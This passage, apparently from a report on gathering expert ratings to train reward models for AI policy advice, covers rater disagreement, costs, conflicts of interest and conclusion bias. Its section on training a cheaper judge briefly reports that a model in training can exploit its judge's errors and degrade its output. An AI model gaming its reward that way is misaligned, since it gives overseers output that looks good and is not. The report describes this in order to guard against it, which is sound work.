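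For the testing memo, the developer should collect private ratings before and after any discussion. Discussion groups should be small and separate, and at least two should rate the same memos as a check. The first ratings should stay anonymous during the discussion, especially if a junior official is in a group with the former head of a regulator. Facilitators should ask for reasons and evidence without asking people to settle on a number.

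### Keeping disagreement as data

Some researchers think reducing disagreement is often the wrong aim. When people read a text carefully and still judge it differently, the developer may learn something from the difference about the text or the people who will use it. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked many people how likely one sentence was to be true given another. Disagreements persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and supplied more context. In many cases, the answers looked more like two distinct opinions than one opinion with noise around it.

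On this view, the developer should store the whole distribution of ratings. Two memos may both average 5, one because every expert gave it a 5 and the other because half gave it a 2 and half gave it an 8. The first memo is mediocre, but the second may depend on an assumption that half the experts reject, and a minister would want to know what that assumption is. In a pairwise comparison, suppose six of ten experts prefer memo A. If the developer records only the majority vote, training pushes the reward model's score for A as far above the other memo's score as possible. If the developer instead records a 60% preference, the best-fitting difference between the scores under the Bradley-Terry formula is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, which correctly represents a close call.

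The case for keeping the full distribution of expert ratings is especially strong for strategic advice, because the decision often depends on the questions experts dispute. A filter like TASTE's removes many of these questions. A model trained only on cases where experts confidently agree will get no training in how to handle the disputed ones, and may learn to write as if they were equally clear.

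But a distribution of ratings also preserves the raters' mistakes. If four of ten experts prefer memo B because they misread a table in memo A, a label of 60% teaches the model that A is only slightly better. In TASTE, more than a quarter of the coded disagreements came from misreading or unclear material. Ratings also vary for no reason the rater could defend, as happened when the business experts rescored proposals three months later. The developer can separate some of this noise by asking the same experts to rate a sample again. If individuals keep reversing their own preferences, the spread is mostly random error and averaging is appropriate. If each person gives the same answer again, the spread reflects a lasting difference between the experts, which the developer should try to identify before deciding what to store.

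### Sorting disputes by cause

The developer can identify the cause of a disagreement by changing one thing at a time and asking the experts to rate again. The developer should question each expert privately. A gap between the experts' ratings counts as closed if it is no bigger than the change in the same experts' ratings when they rerate an unchanged memo.

1. Ask each expert to state in one sentence what the memo claims on the disputed point. If their answers differ, the dispute is about reading. Correct the misreading or rewrite the passage, then collect new ratings.
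2. If they read the memo the same way, give them the same values, for example a loss of 100 units for a serious incident and 3 for the delay. If the gap closes, the dispute is about values.
3. If it remains, restore each expert's own values and give them all the same empirical assumption, for example that testing cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. If the gap closes, the dispute is about facts or forecasts.
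4. If neither change is enough, fix both together. If that closes the gap, the experts disagree about values and facts at once. Any gap that still remains concerns the quality of the reasoning or something that the questions missed.

The three experts who judged the memo's recommendation earlier show how this works. When Expert B accepts the ministry's figure for the delay, B's answer changes from a loss of 3 units to a gain of 2, the same as Expert A's, so A and B disagreed about values. Expert C already accepted the ministry's values and reaches a gain of 2 only when assuming that testing cuts the risk to 5%, so A and C disagreed about an empirical question.

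Each kind of dispute needs a different label. After correcting a misreading, the developer should train on the new rating and keep the old one only to track how often misreading occurs. For a dispute about values, the ministry's stated priorities should decide the label. If the ministry has not stated any, the model should learn to present the choice and what each set of priorities implies. For an empirical dispute, the developer should keep the experts' separate estimates with their reasons and look for a forecast or evidence that could decide between them. If none exists, the distribution of their estimates is the most accurate label, and the minister would learn from a good memo that informed people disagree about how much testing would reduce the risk.

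Averaging is best suited to disagreements about reasoning, provided the raters come from different backgrounds. The developer should still check a sample of these disagreements by hand, since a lone dissenter may have noticed a fault that the other raters missed.

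## Estimating the cost of scarce raters

Sorting disputes by cause takes several rounds with each expert, and few people can judge advice on AI strategy. Before commissioning a large set of ratings, the developer should estimate how many suitable people exist, how many hours they could give and how many ratings they could produce in that time. A large AI company can afford a training set of 10,000 items, but finding people to rate it is much harder.

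### The pool of raters

By one public count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 worked on AI governance, policy and advocacy. Such counts depend heavily on definitions. This one covered organisations that focus on AI safety, so it left out many academics and Chinese groups. It probably also included some people at broad policy institutes who work on other subjects. It included 25 people at OpenAI, while another put the company's safety staff at about 200.

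Most of these 1,100 people could not grade the whole testing memo. An interpretability researcher may know nothing about regulators, and a campaigner may never have weighed a policy's side effects. If half of the governance group and a tenth of the technical group could grade it competently, that leaves 310 people. If one in five of them agrees to spend 40 hours a year on rating, the developer has about 60 raters and 2,400 hours. The share who are competent and the share who would agree are both guesses. If each is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the supply could be as low as 600 hours or as high as 9,600.

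Superforecasters add some capacity. Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* advertises a network of nearly 200 professional superforecasters, but this is the seller's own figure and doesn't show how many of them know much about AI. There are many more lawyers and former regulators who could check parts of the memo. The scarcest people are those who can judge whether the memo as a whole has missed something important.

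The size of the pool also depends on how much experience the developer requires. Training fellowships in AI safety expected that they would produce more than 2,000 graduates in 2026, and Baig and colleagues accepted raters with as little as six months' experience. Senior people are much scarcer, and organisations also need them to supervise those graduates, so the time they spend rating memos may leave them less time for junior colleagues.

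### The price of an hour

Baig and colleagues paid their raters "professional rates" but gave no figure. The budgets below assume $150 an hour. A specialist on a salary of $200,000 costs about $100 for each of 2,000 working hours, and the other $50 allows for overheads and recruitment. This is not a market price, but the totals scale with the rate, so every figure doubles at $300 an hour. Quotes from recruitment firms are sellers' figures, and a developer who gets them should ask how much of the fee reaches the expert, because that determines who accepts the work.

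### The cost of TASTE

Baig and colleagues divided TASTE's 45 research questions into nine groups of five. For each group, four researchers each spent 90 minutes rating alone and 60 minutes in discussion. That comes to 90 person-hours, or $13,500 at the assumed rate. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, so each usable pair took about one person-hour and cost about $147.

That figure is too favorable, because the pairs overlap. The 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, so each proposal appears 3.7 times on average. A developer can turn one rater's scores for 20 proposals into as many as 190 pairs, but the rater has made only 20 judgments. Before Baig and colleagues limited how often a proposal could appear, one proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. Using each proposal only once would have given them at most 25 pairs, at 3.6 hours and $540 each. The 92 overlapping pairs provide more information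 than 25 separate pairs would, but less than 92 separate pairs would.

Failed batches also cost money. If the 24 extra questions that Baig and colleagues left out took as long per question as the others, those questions took another 48 person-hours, which raises the cost of a usable pair to $225. In a separate exercise, researchers compared AI-written proposals with human-written ones without discussing them or reporting their confidence. The researchers agreed only about half the time, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the exercise needed more time and a discussion stage. A developer who skips discussion and confidence reporting to save money may end up with nearly worthless ratings.

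### The cost of LMCA

One LMCA rating of a short position and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes and costs $12.50 to $37.50. Discussion costs more. Meetings about 52 critiques took seven to eight hours with at least four people present, which comes to 28 to 32 person-hours, or a little over half a person-hour per critique. Cooper and colleagues did not count the time spent on written discussion.

The table scales both projects to 10,000 items at $150 an hour. It assumes that checking a rating takes as long as making it.

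| What the developer buys for each item | Person-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One TASTE score for a proposal, without discussion | 1,000 | $150,000 |
| One short LMCA rating | 830 to 2,500 | $125,000 to $375,000 |
| One short LMCA rating, checked later by the same person | 1,700 to 5,000 | $250,000 to $750,000 |
| Four short LMCA ratings and a discussion | 8,700 to 16,200 | $1.3 million to $2.4 million |
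| One usable TASTE pair | 9,800 | $1.5 million |

"10,000 expert ratings" can therefore mean anything from a few months of work for a small team to several years of work for the whole pool. Policy memos would take longer. TASTE's proposals were about 280 words long, and researchers spent about six minutes on each before discussion. At that pace, a 2,000-word memo would take 43 minutes, and rating 10,000 memos once each would take about 7,100 hours and cost $1.1 million. A leading AI company could easily pay that, but the work would take the whole pool about three years at the 2,400 hours a year estimated above. A higher fee would help only if it persuaded more qualified people to take part.

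### More items or more raters per item

With a fixed number of ratings, the developer can collect one rating on many memos or several ratings on fewer. For training, the arithmetic usually favours more memos. Suppose the developer wants to learn how much a staffing plan improves a memo by comparing the scores of memos with and without one. Let n be the number of memos, k the number of raters for each and W the variance of a single rater's random error. Let U be the variance in quality that comes from everything other than the staffing plan. The variance of the developer's estimate is then proportional to:

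(U + W/k) / n

If the developer can afford B ratings in total, n is B/k, and the expression becomes:

(kU + W) / B

This is smallest when k is 1. Extra raters reduce only the random error in the ratings, whereas extra memos also average out the other differences between memos. If U is 1 and W is 4, one rating on each of 10,000 memos gives 5/10,000. Four ratings on each of 2,500 memos gives 8/10,000, and the developer would need 16,000 ratings to reach 5/10,000 with four ratings per memo.

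The answer changes if memos are expensive to prepare. If each memo costs c to write and check, and each rating costs t, the best number of raters is:

k = √(Wc / Ut)

An AI system can write a memo for almost nothing, so one rater per memo is enough. If checking each memo before experts see it costs $100 of a lawyer's time, and each rating costs $50, the best number of raters per memo is 2.8, or about three.

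These formulas assume that errors are independent across memos, so the developer has to spread the memos among many raters. If one person rates everything, that person's preferences affect every label, and adding memos will not average them out. LMCA comes close to having a single rater, since Cooper gave 65% of the ratings in the 2025 version. With four ratings per critique, the same effort would have covered about 364 critiques instead of 951.

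The developer can still measure disagreement without paying for several ratings of every critique. Cooper and Oesterheld both rated 209 critiques, about a fifth of the dataset. On the project's weighted distance measure, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.208. This overlap was enough to show that a second expert was closer to the main rater than any model was.

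A test set needs more raters per item because the developer uses it to judge individual models, and label errors distort their scores. Suppose one model picks the better memo in 80% of pairs and another in 70%, but only 75% of the labels are correct. If the errors are independent, the models will score 65% and 60%, which is half the true difference. A perfect model would score only 75%. If seven independent raters who are each right 75% of the time vote on every pair, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, and the measured difference will be 8.6 points.

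Adding more pairs with single labels would also help the developer tell which model is better, but not how good either model is or whether a particular failure is the model's mistake or the rater's. A test set can also be much smaller than a training set, and the developer can reuse it for many models. Seven ratings on each of 200 memos would take about 1,000 hours and cost $150,000. Different people should label the test and training sets, or a model will score higher for learning the raters' personal tastes.

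### Training a cheaper judge

The developer could also try to get more training out of each expert judgment. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used an expert's written criticism to train a cheaper judge, which then supplied the rewards. In their main setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an AI safety project. The "expert" was a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the judge was another copy of Haiku.

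The procedure had four steps:

1. The expert wrote a detailed report on each of several thousand plans and gave each plan a score out of 100.
2. Ye and Benton trained the judge to reproduce these reports and scores.
3. The model that wrote the plans then trained for 250 steps with the judge's scores as its reward.
4. The expert assessed a fresh batch of the model's latest plans, Ye and Benton updated the judge, and training continued.

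Fresh criticism matters because a model in training can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. For comparison, Ye and Benton trained another copy of Haiku directly on the expert's scores, which raised its average score by 18 points. The procedure achieved the same improvement with a tenth as many expert assessments. However, Haiku achieved 39% of that improvement even with an untrained copy of itself as the judge, provided training stopped before the expert's scores began to fall.

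The results were less impressive when a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learned to write short stories. It achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with as little as a twentieth of the expert assessments, but needed a third of them to achieve all of it.

The story experiments also suggest that experts should explain their ratings. When Ye and Benton trained a judge only on the expert's scores, training against it began to make the stories worse within 200 steps in every round, even after updates. A judge trained on written criticism was much more robust, and it learned as much from the criticism alone as from criticism with scores. If this holds for people, the developer may be wasting the most valuable part of an expert's time by asking only for a number.

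Ye and Benton tried showing the expert the stories on which the judge's scores varied most or differed most from the expert's, but this worked no better than choosing stories at random. Cooper and colleagues similarly added AI-written critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed when building LMCA. Selecting for disagreement may still be a good way to find hard items for a test, even if it doesn't make training more efficient.

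A tenfold saving with human experts is still too uncertain to budget on. Ye and Benton used Opus 4.5 as the expert, which they acknowledge simplifies the problem. Opus could assess thousands of plans between rounds of training, whereas a panel of officials might take months and get tired or bored. Different human experts would also give the judge conflicting criticism, and it might need many more examples to learn from them than from a single model. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, which may have made it easier to train Haiku to imitate Opus. Ye and Benton also studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

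These experiments measured success by the expert's score, so a judge that copied the expert's blind spots would look just as successful. If Opus undervalued staffing plans, Haiku, which costs a tenth as much, would learn to leave them out.

The method also needs many assessments at the start. The smaller of the two Haiku runs used 3,000 in the first round and 1,500 more in each later round. If a human expert needs half an hour to read a plan and write a useful report, the first batch would take 1,500 hours and cost $225,000, and each later batch would take 750 hours and cost $112,500. The first two batches would use nearly all of the pool's 2,400 hours for the year. Starting with far fewer assessments may not work, since training Qwen's judge on a small number initially made it agree less with the expert.

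A trial with human experts could start by testing only the judge. Experts would write critiques of 3,000 memos, and the developer would check whether a judge trained on those critiques predicts the preferences of held-out experts better than an untrained judge. If it doesn't, the developer can stop before paying for further rounds.

### People who are missing from the panel

People who agree to rate memos for 40 hours a year may differ from those who are too busy. Former heads of regulators, senior officials and people running testing teams have little free time, and they are also the most likely to know why a plan fails in practice. TASTE's raters came from a research fellowship and an independent research centre, where recruiting people for such work is easier.

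Leaving out experts who are too busy to rate can matter even if it doesn't change the average score much. Suppose 30% of all qualified experts would notice that the testing institute cannot hire enough specialists, but only 5% of those with time to rate would. A panel of five drawn from all qualified experts would have an 83% chance of including someone who spots the problem, compared with 23% for a panel of five drawn only from those with time to rate.

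The developer can ask busy people to do less. A former regulator could spend 15 minutes reading a two-page summary and name the most important thing the memo has missed, without scoring anything. Other raters could then judge how serious the omission is. A few such people could also review the rubric before anyone uses it, so that their knowledge affects thousands of ratings they don't have time to make themselves. A summary may hide some faults, though, so reading one works better for finding gaps in the plan than errors in the reasoning.

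### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who know most about testing AI models work for organisations with a stake in the memo. An engineer at an AI company may prefer memos that oppose the requirement. Someone at the testing institute may favour a memo that would give it more power and a larger budget, and so may a consultant who sells safety tests. People who hope to work for one of these organisations have a similar interest, even if they have nothing to declare yet.

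Excluding only some of the biased raters can make the panel less balanced. Suppose 20 of the 60 willing raters work for AI companies and underrate pro-testing memos by one point. Another 15 work for testing bodies or campaign groups and overrate the same memos by one point, and the other 25 are unbiased. The average error across all 60 is about −0.1 points. If the developer excludes only the company employees, the error becomes about +0.4. Excluding both groups reduces the error to zero but leaves only 25 raters and 1,000 hours a year.

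A better rule is to limit what each person grades. A company engineer can check whether the proposed tests are feasible but should not score the recommendation. The developer should ask raters to declare their employers, funders, investments and recent job applications, then compare how people with and without a stake score the same memos. A consistent difference would be a reason to exclude a group from that topic. It wouldn't prove that money caused the difference, because people who already favour testing may be more likely to take jobs at a testing institute.

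The developer also has a conflict of interest. An AI company that trains a policy adviser would have to obey the testing requirement that the adviser recommends, and it chooses the raters, pays them and decides which ratings to discard. An outside body could recruit the panel, keep the test set and publish the rules for discarding ratings in advance. Baig and colleagues reported their raters' judgments anonymously. Anonymity helps people to be frank with a sponsor or employer, but it prevents readers from checking for conflicts, so an auditor should hold the raters' names and declarations of interest.

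Rotating raters limits the influence of any one person. If someone scores memos with a certain feature two points too high and supplies 65% of the ratings, the average error on those memos is 1.3 points. Limiting each person to 10% of the ratings reduces it to 0.2. The developer should assign memos at random, so that one person doesn't supply all the ratings on a topic, and give every new rater some of the same memos to see who scores more harshly. Training 60 raters for two hours each would take 120 hours, a small part of the budget.

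Rotation also makes it harder for a model to learn an individual's tastes in place of good judgment. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' ratings, the models often relied on simple rules about which techniques each researcher liked. Such rules are less useful when there are many raters. But in a pool of a few hundred people who read one another's work, a new panel may have similar preferences to the old one.

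## Testing whether experts reward reasoning or familiar conclusions

Rotating raters does little to correct a preference that most of the pool shares. Almost all the AI governance specialists whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed want developers to assess risks before deployment, so a memo recommending tests before release will usually go to raters who already agree with it. If they give the memo an 8, the score may reflect good reasoning, but it may also reflect conclusion bias, in which raters score an argument higher because they already accept its conclusion. The two can't be distinguished from the score alone, but they can be with an experiment. Researchers have given experts texts that share a method or argument but differ in their conclusions or authors, and compared the scores.

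### The same method with opposite results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 referees of a behaviourist psychology journal to review a short, invented paper. It described an experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them less interested in puzzles once the rewards stop. Critics of behaviourism said rewards had this effect, and behaviourists mostly denied it.

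All the referees read the same introduction and method. For one group, the results favoured the behaviourist view. For another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the results went against it. A third group saw no results. The last two groups saw ambiguous results, with a discussion section that argued for the behaviourist view in one group and against it in the other. The table shows the average ratings from the 67 referees who replied, on a scale from 0 to 6.

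| What referees rated | Favourable results | Unfavourable results | No results | Ambiguous results, favourable discussion | Ambiguous results, unfavourable discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

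Referees rated an identical method 1.8 points higher when the results agreed with their presumed views, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The groups were small, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 3.5 points. The confidence intervals printed in the paper are unreliable because they are centred on the test statistics instead of the differences. Mahoney inferred the referees' views from their link to the journal rather than asking them.

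The most telling result involved a typing error in the method section, which said that eight children had been divided into groups of three, an impossible split. Ten of the 14 referees who saw unfavourable results pointed this out, compared with only 3 of the 12 who saw favourable results. The referees could apparently find the mistake, but they looked harder when they disliked the conclusion.

Emerson and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine in 2010, with a larger sample. They sent 210 reviewers one of two versions of a clinical trial report that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. They reported that 97% of reviewers recommended the positive version, compared with 80% for the other. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other, although both contained the same errors. Methods scores differed less, at 8.2 for the positive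 version and 7.5 for the other out of ten. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), lists the same three effects. The experiment measured a preference for positive results, which may differ from a preference for results that match what a reviewer already believed.

Effects in later studies may be smaller still. In a preregistered field experiment, researchers sent dummy submissions to reviewers. Discover's report on the experiment notes that the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects. A developer should expect some conclusion bias among experts, but shouldn't assume it will be as large as in Mahoney's study.

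### Parapsychologists and sceptics

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested people on both sides of the dispute over telepathy. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 members of sceptics' organisations and asked them to assess an invented experiment. About 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. The experiment was either well or badly designed, and its results either supported telepathy or did not, according to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013). The bad versions had weaknesses in areas such as randomising the trials and separating the sender from the receiver.

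Both the sceptics and the people with unorthodox beliefs gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with them. The tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though the difference was only marginally significant. So experts who defend the mainstream view can also show this bias, and may show more of it.

Koehler also ran a laboratory experiment in which science graduate students first read background material that gave them weak or strong beliefs about made-up issues. They too preferred studies that agreed with their beliefs, especially when those beliefs were strong. Because Koehler had created the beliefs, the students can't have acquired them by being good judges of evidence.

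Both of Koehler's studies found more bias in broad judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than in narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This favours narrow questions in a rubric. Written comments were less useful for detecting the bias. Most were negative whatever the study's quality, and the parapsychologists criticised good and bad designs equally. A developer who reads only experts' explanations could therefore miss a bias that is clear in their scores.

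### Experts on policy and politics

Tetlock also studied how experts protect their theories. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), he asked specialists in foreign policy and history about events that could have gone differently. One theory holds that states band together against any country that threatens to become too powerful, which implies that Hitler was bound to fail. Tetlock asked whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if its air force had kept attacking British airfields and radar stations. Experts who believed the theory were more likely to reject such possibilities. They seldom denied that the initial change could have happened, and more often said that it would have made no difference in the end.

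That pattern doesn't prove bias, since an expert may hold the theory because the alternatives are implausible. But the experts who most disliked ambiguity and unfinished questions defended their theories hardest, whatever those theories were, which is more suspicious. Tetlock found that experts also defended their thinking after failed forecasts. Those whose predictions had failed rated the soundness of their original analysis between 6.3 and 7.1 on a nine-point scale, depending on the subject, almost as high as the 6.5 to 7.6 given by experts whose predictions had come true.

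Tetlock asked experts to react to imagined discoveries in Soviet archives that either supported or contradicted their views. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that all kinds of experts readily accepted welcome documents as authentic and representative, but questioned both qualities when the documents were unwelcome. Experts who relied on one big theory, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did this more than the flexible thinkers he called foxes. Hedgehogs also defended the double standard, arguing that challenges to established knowledge deserve extra scrutiny. But they responded less than foxes to the quality of the evidence that challenged them, which seems inconsistent with that defence.

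In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) studied staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, who do much the same work as the testing memo's readers. One task was to read a small table of results in which the raw numbers pointed the wrong way. For example, if 220 of 300 people improved with a treatment and 100 of 120 improved without it, more people improved with the treatment, but the rate was lower (73% against 83%). The professionals did worse when such figures were presented as evidence on minimum wages and poverty than when they were about a skin cream, and their mistakes tended to follow their political views. Because the arithmetic was the same, this was a failure of reasoning rather than a reasonable difference of opinion about minimum wages. In another experiment, discussion appeared to reduce some of the professionals'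 biases.

### Changing the author

Experts' ratings can also depend on who they think made a claim. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who Said or What Said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. They randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, attributed it to one outside the mainstream, or gave no source. Replacing a mainstream name with a non-mainstream one reduced agreement by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Yet 82% of participants said people should judge a statement only by its content.

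Removing the name also reduced agreement, so some of the effect may have come from the prestige of the mainstream names rather than hostility to the others. Javdani and Chang measured agreement with short statements, and it can be reasonable to trust a specialist on a claim that one has no time to check. Such trust is harder to justify when the reader can see the whole argument.

*Nobel and Novice* (Huber et al., 2022) tested the effect on a full research paper written by a Nobel laureate in economics and a little-known early-career researcher. More than 500 reviewers assessed the paper with only the laureate's name, only the junior researcher's name or no name on it. About 23% recommended rejection when they saw the laureate's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw the junior researcher's. Similarly, a famous institute's logo on the testing memo could outweigh a serious mistake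 in the text.

### Experts who resisted, and experts worth keeping despite bias

Judges did better in an experiment by Kahan and colleagues (2016), *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* The researchers gave legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem asked whether people who had left containers of water in a desert had broken a law against littering. The researchers changed whom the water was for, with undocumented immigrants in one version, but kept the legal question the same. Members of the public split along ideological lines. Judges with different outlooks mostly gave the same answers, and so did lawyers.

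The judges' resistance was limited to legal questions. When Kahan and colleagues asked them about the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana, they divided much as the public did. Professional training seems to have given them a shared way of reading statutes, but it had little effect on their other opinions. This supports sending the memo's legal claims to lawyers, but it gives no reason to trust lawyers to be neutral on whether testing would make AI safer.

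Biased experts can still be useful. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, linked nearly 100,000 grant applications to the committees that assessed them at the US National Institutes of Health. Li treated a committee member as close to an applicant's field if the member had cited the applicant's earlier work, and measured research quality by later publications and citations. Reviewers favoured applicants in their own area, but were also better at telling which of those applications were good. Their extra knowledge slightly outweighed their bias, so committees of only impartial outsiders might have chosen worse research.

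Li studied favouritism towards a field rather than a conclusion, but the trade-off is probably similar for the memo, since the people who understand testing best also tend to have opinions about it. A developer should measure both a rater's bias and ability to notice faults before removing that rater.

### Lower scores for novel proposals

A conclusion can be unwelcome simply because it is new. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment at a leading US medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of 150 research proposals, without revealing who had written them. They measured each proposal's novelty by how many of the pairs of medical subject terms attached to it had never appeared together in the published literature.

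Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, in contrast to Li's findings. Specialists may see more faults in familiar work, and the reviewers in this experiment had no known colleagues to favour. The direction of expert bias evidently depends on the setting, so a developer can't correct for it with a figure from someone else's study.

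Some of the lower scores may be justified, since new ideas often fail, and Boudreau and colleagues had no record of which proposals would have succeeded. But a strategic adviser is most useful when it notices something its readers have missed, and a model trained on ratings that penalize unfamiliar recommendations may learn to stop making them.

### The Bayesian defence

It can be rational to doubt an argument because its conclusion is surprising. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why. Suppose that people can find a convincing argument for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. An expert reads a convincing argument that testing would halve the risk of a serious incident. If the expert's prior probability for the claim (the probability before reading) was 0.8, the new probability is:

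(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.92

For an expert who started at 0.2, it is:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.43

Both experts responded correctly to the same argument, though one still thinks the claim is probably false. *Polarization and disagreement*, an article from the Center for Advanced Studies at LMU Munich, makes the general point that background beliefs should affect how people respond to evidence, but that bias begins when those beliefs have too much influence.

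This defence applies when experts judge whether a claim is true, but not when they judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, if testing does 5 units of good, delay does 3 units of harm and nothing else matters, then the ministry should require testing. An expert who doubts the figure of 5 can still accept that inference, and an expert who wants testing for other reasons should reject it if the harm from delay is changed to 8. Neither judgment depends on the prior probability of the conclusion.

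The two experts should also agree about the strength of the argument. The first expert's odds moved from 4 to 1 in favour to 12 to 1 in favour, and the second's moved from 4 to 1 against to 4 to 3 against. In both cases the argument multiplied the odds in favour by 3, which is 0.9 divided by 0.3. A rater who reports how far an argument should move a reader gives the developer a measure that people with different priors can agree on. In practice, raters may still disagree about the 0.9 and the 0.3, because those figures also depend on background knowledge.

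A more ambitious version of the defence comes from a Bayesian analysis in Koehler's paper, which suggests that scientists may be justified in using a study's results to judge its quality. Suppose that half of all studies are good, that good ones reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that bad ones do so 50% of the time. A reader who thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true should expect a good study to support it 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). For that reader, the chance that a study is good rises from 50% to 60% if it supports the claim and falls to 34% if it contradicts it.

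That reasoning makes sense when reviewers can't see all of the work. Mahoney's referees couldn't visit the laboratory, and a strange result might have been a sign of carelessness there. Experts rating a policy memo can see much more, because its argument is on the page and clerks have already checked its statutes and budgets. An expert might still sensibly spend more time checking a surprising memo, as hedgehogs say they do. But the scores would then mislead the developer, because experts would mark down a mistake in a surprising memo that they would miss in an unsurprising one.

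The developer also risks counting the experts' opinions twice if it combines their scores for the reasoning with their separate estimates of how likely the claim is to be true. Raters who doubt the claim may already have lowered their reasoning scores, so their doubt would affect the result through both numbers.

Tetlock's data suggest that many experts resist contrary evidence more than the Bayesian defence can justify. He asked experts in advance how much various outcomes should change their minds, then checked whether their minds changed. By LeCompte's account, hedgehogs made 80% of the change that Bayes' theorem required when events supported them and 19% when events did not. For foxes the figures were 60% and 59%, so they changed their minds too little, but by about as much in either case. A strong prior can't explain the hedgehogs' pattern, because Tetlock's calculation already took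 each expert's prior into account.

### An audit for the ministry's memo

The developer can test its own panel with four versions of each memo, each pairing strong or weak reasoning with a familiar or unfamiliar conclusion. Koehler's telepathy study had this structure, as did an experiment on students by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*. Students accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. They accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions (71%) than valid arguments with unbelievable ones (56%).

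Suppose that the ministry's panel produces these average scores out of ten (the figures are invented):

| | Familiar recommendation | Unfamiliar recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Flawed reasoning | 6.1 | 4.5 |

Sound reasoning raises a memo's rating by 1.4 points and a familiar recommendation raises it by 1.6, and neither effect depends on the other. So experts rate the flawed memo with the familiar recommendation higher than the sound memo with the unfamiliar one, 6.1 to 5.9. A model trained on comparisons between those two would learn to prefer the flawed memo. Comparisons between memos with the same recommendation would still teach it to prefer sound reasoning.

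Another panel might give sound memos 7.5 when the recommendation is familiar and 7.2 when it is unfamiliar, and give flawed memos 7.3 and 4.5. Familiarity would raise scores by about 1.6 points on average, almost the same as before, but the problem would be worse. These raters would deduct 2.7 points for the flaw in an unfamiliar memo and only 0.2 in a familiar one, much as Mahoney's referees overlooked the typing error when they liked the results. Comparing memos with the same recommendation would no longer be enough, because sound and flawed memos would get nearly the same score when that recommendation is familiar.

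The four memos should differ as little as possible. One way to do this is to change only the loss from delay and the final recommendation. Testing is worth 5 units in every version, based on the same figures as before.

| Loss from delay | Recommendation | Type of memo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | Require testing | Sound and familiar |
| 8 units | Do not require testing | Sound and unfamiliar |
| 8 units | Require testing | Flawed and familiar |
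| 3 units | Do not require testing | Flawed and unfamiliar |

Each figure and each recommendation appears once in a sound memo and once in a flawed one, so neither can explain a difference in quality. The raters must accept the figures as the ministry's own, or an expert who thinks 8 is far too high will mark down the sound but unfamiliar memo for its premises.

A single arithmetical flaw would make the test too narrow, so the developer should prepare memos on several policies and include other kinds of flaws that fit either recommendation equally well, such as generalising from companies that volunteered for a trial. Before the audit, a few people on each side of the debate should check that the flaws are equally serious in both versions. The developer should also test more than one unfamiliar recommendation, since any single one may be unpopular for a good reason that the memo doesn't mention.

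To hide who wrote each memo, the developer should remove names, logos and identifying references, and have one editor put every memo into the same style. Raters should guess the author after scoring each memo, so that the developer can check how well authorship was hidden and whether raters who thought they recognised an author gave different scores.

**Recording prior views.** Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, had 94 participants state what they expected a study to find before they read it. Participants later rated the study's method more highly if the findings had confirmed their expectation. The developer can also ask raters for their views beforehand, but should do so weeks ahead and mix the relevant policies with others, so that raters don't feel committed to an answer they have just given. Each rater should say how much they agree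 with each recommendation and how often they have seen it before, because these can differ. For example, many experts know the case against regulating AI very well but reject it.

No rater should see two versions of the same memo, or they will work out what the test is for. With four policies, each rater can see a sound familiar memo on one, a sound unfamiliar memo on another, a flawed familiar memo on the third, and a flawed unfamiliar memo on the fourth. The developer varies which policy gets which type of memo from rater to rater. Each rater then contributes one score to each cell of the table, so a harsh rater lowers all four averages equally.

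**Analysing the scores.** The developer can fit this equation to the results:

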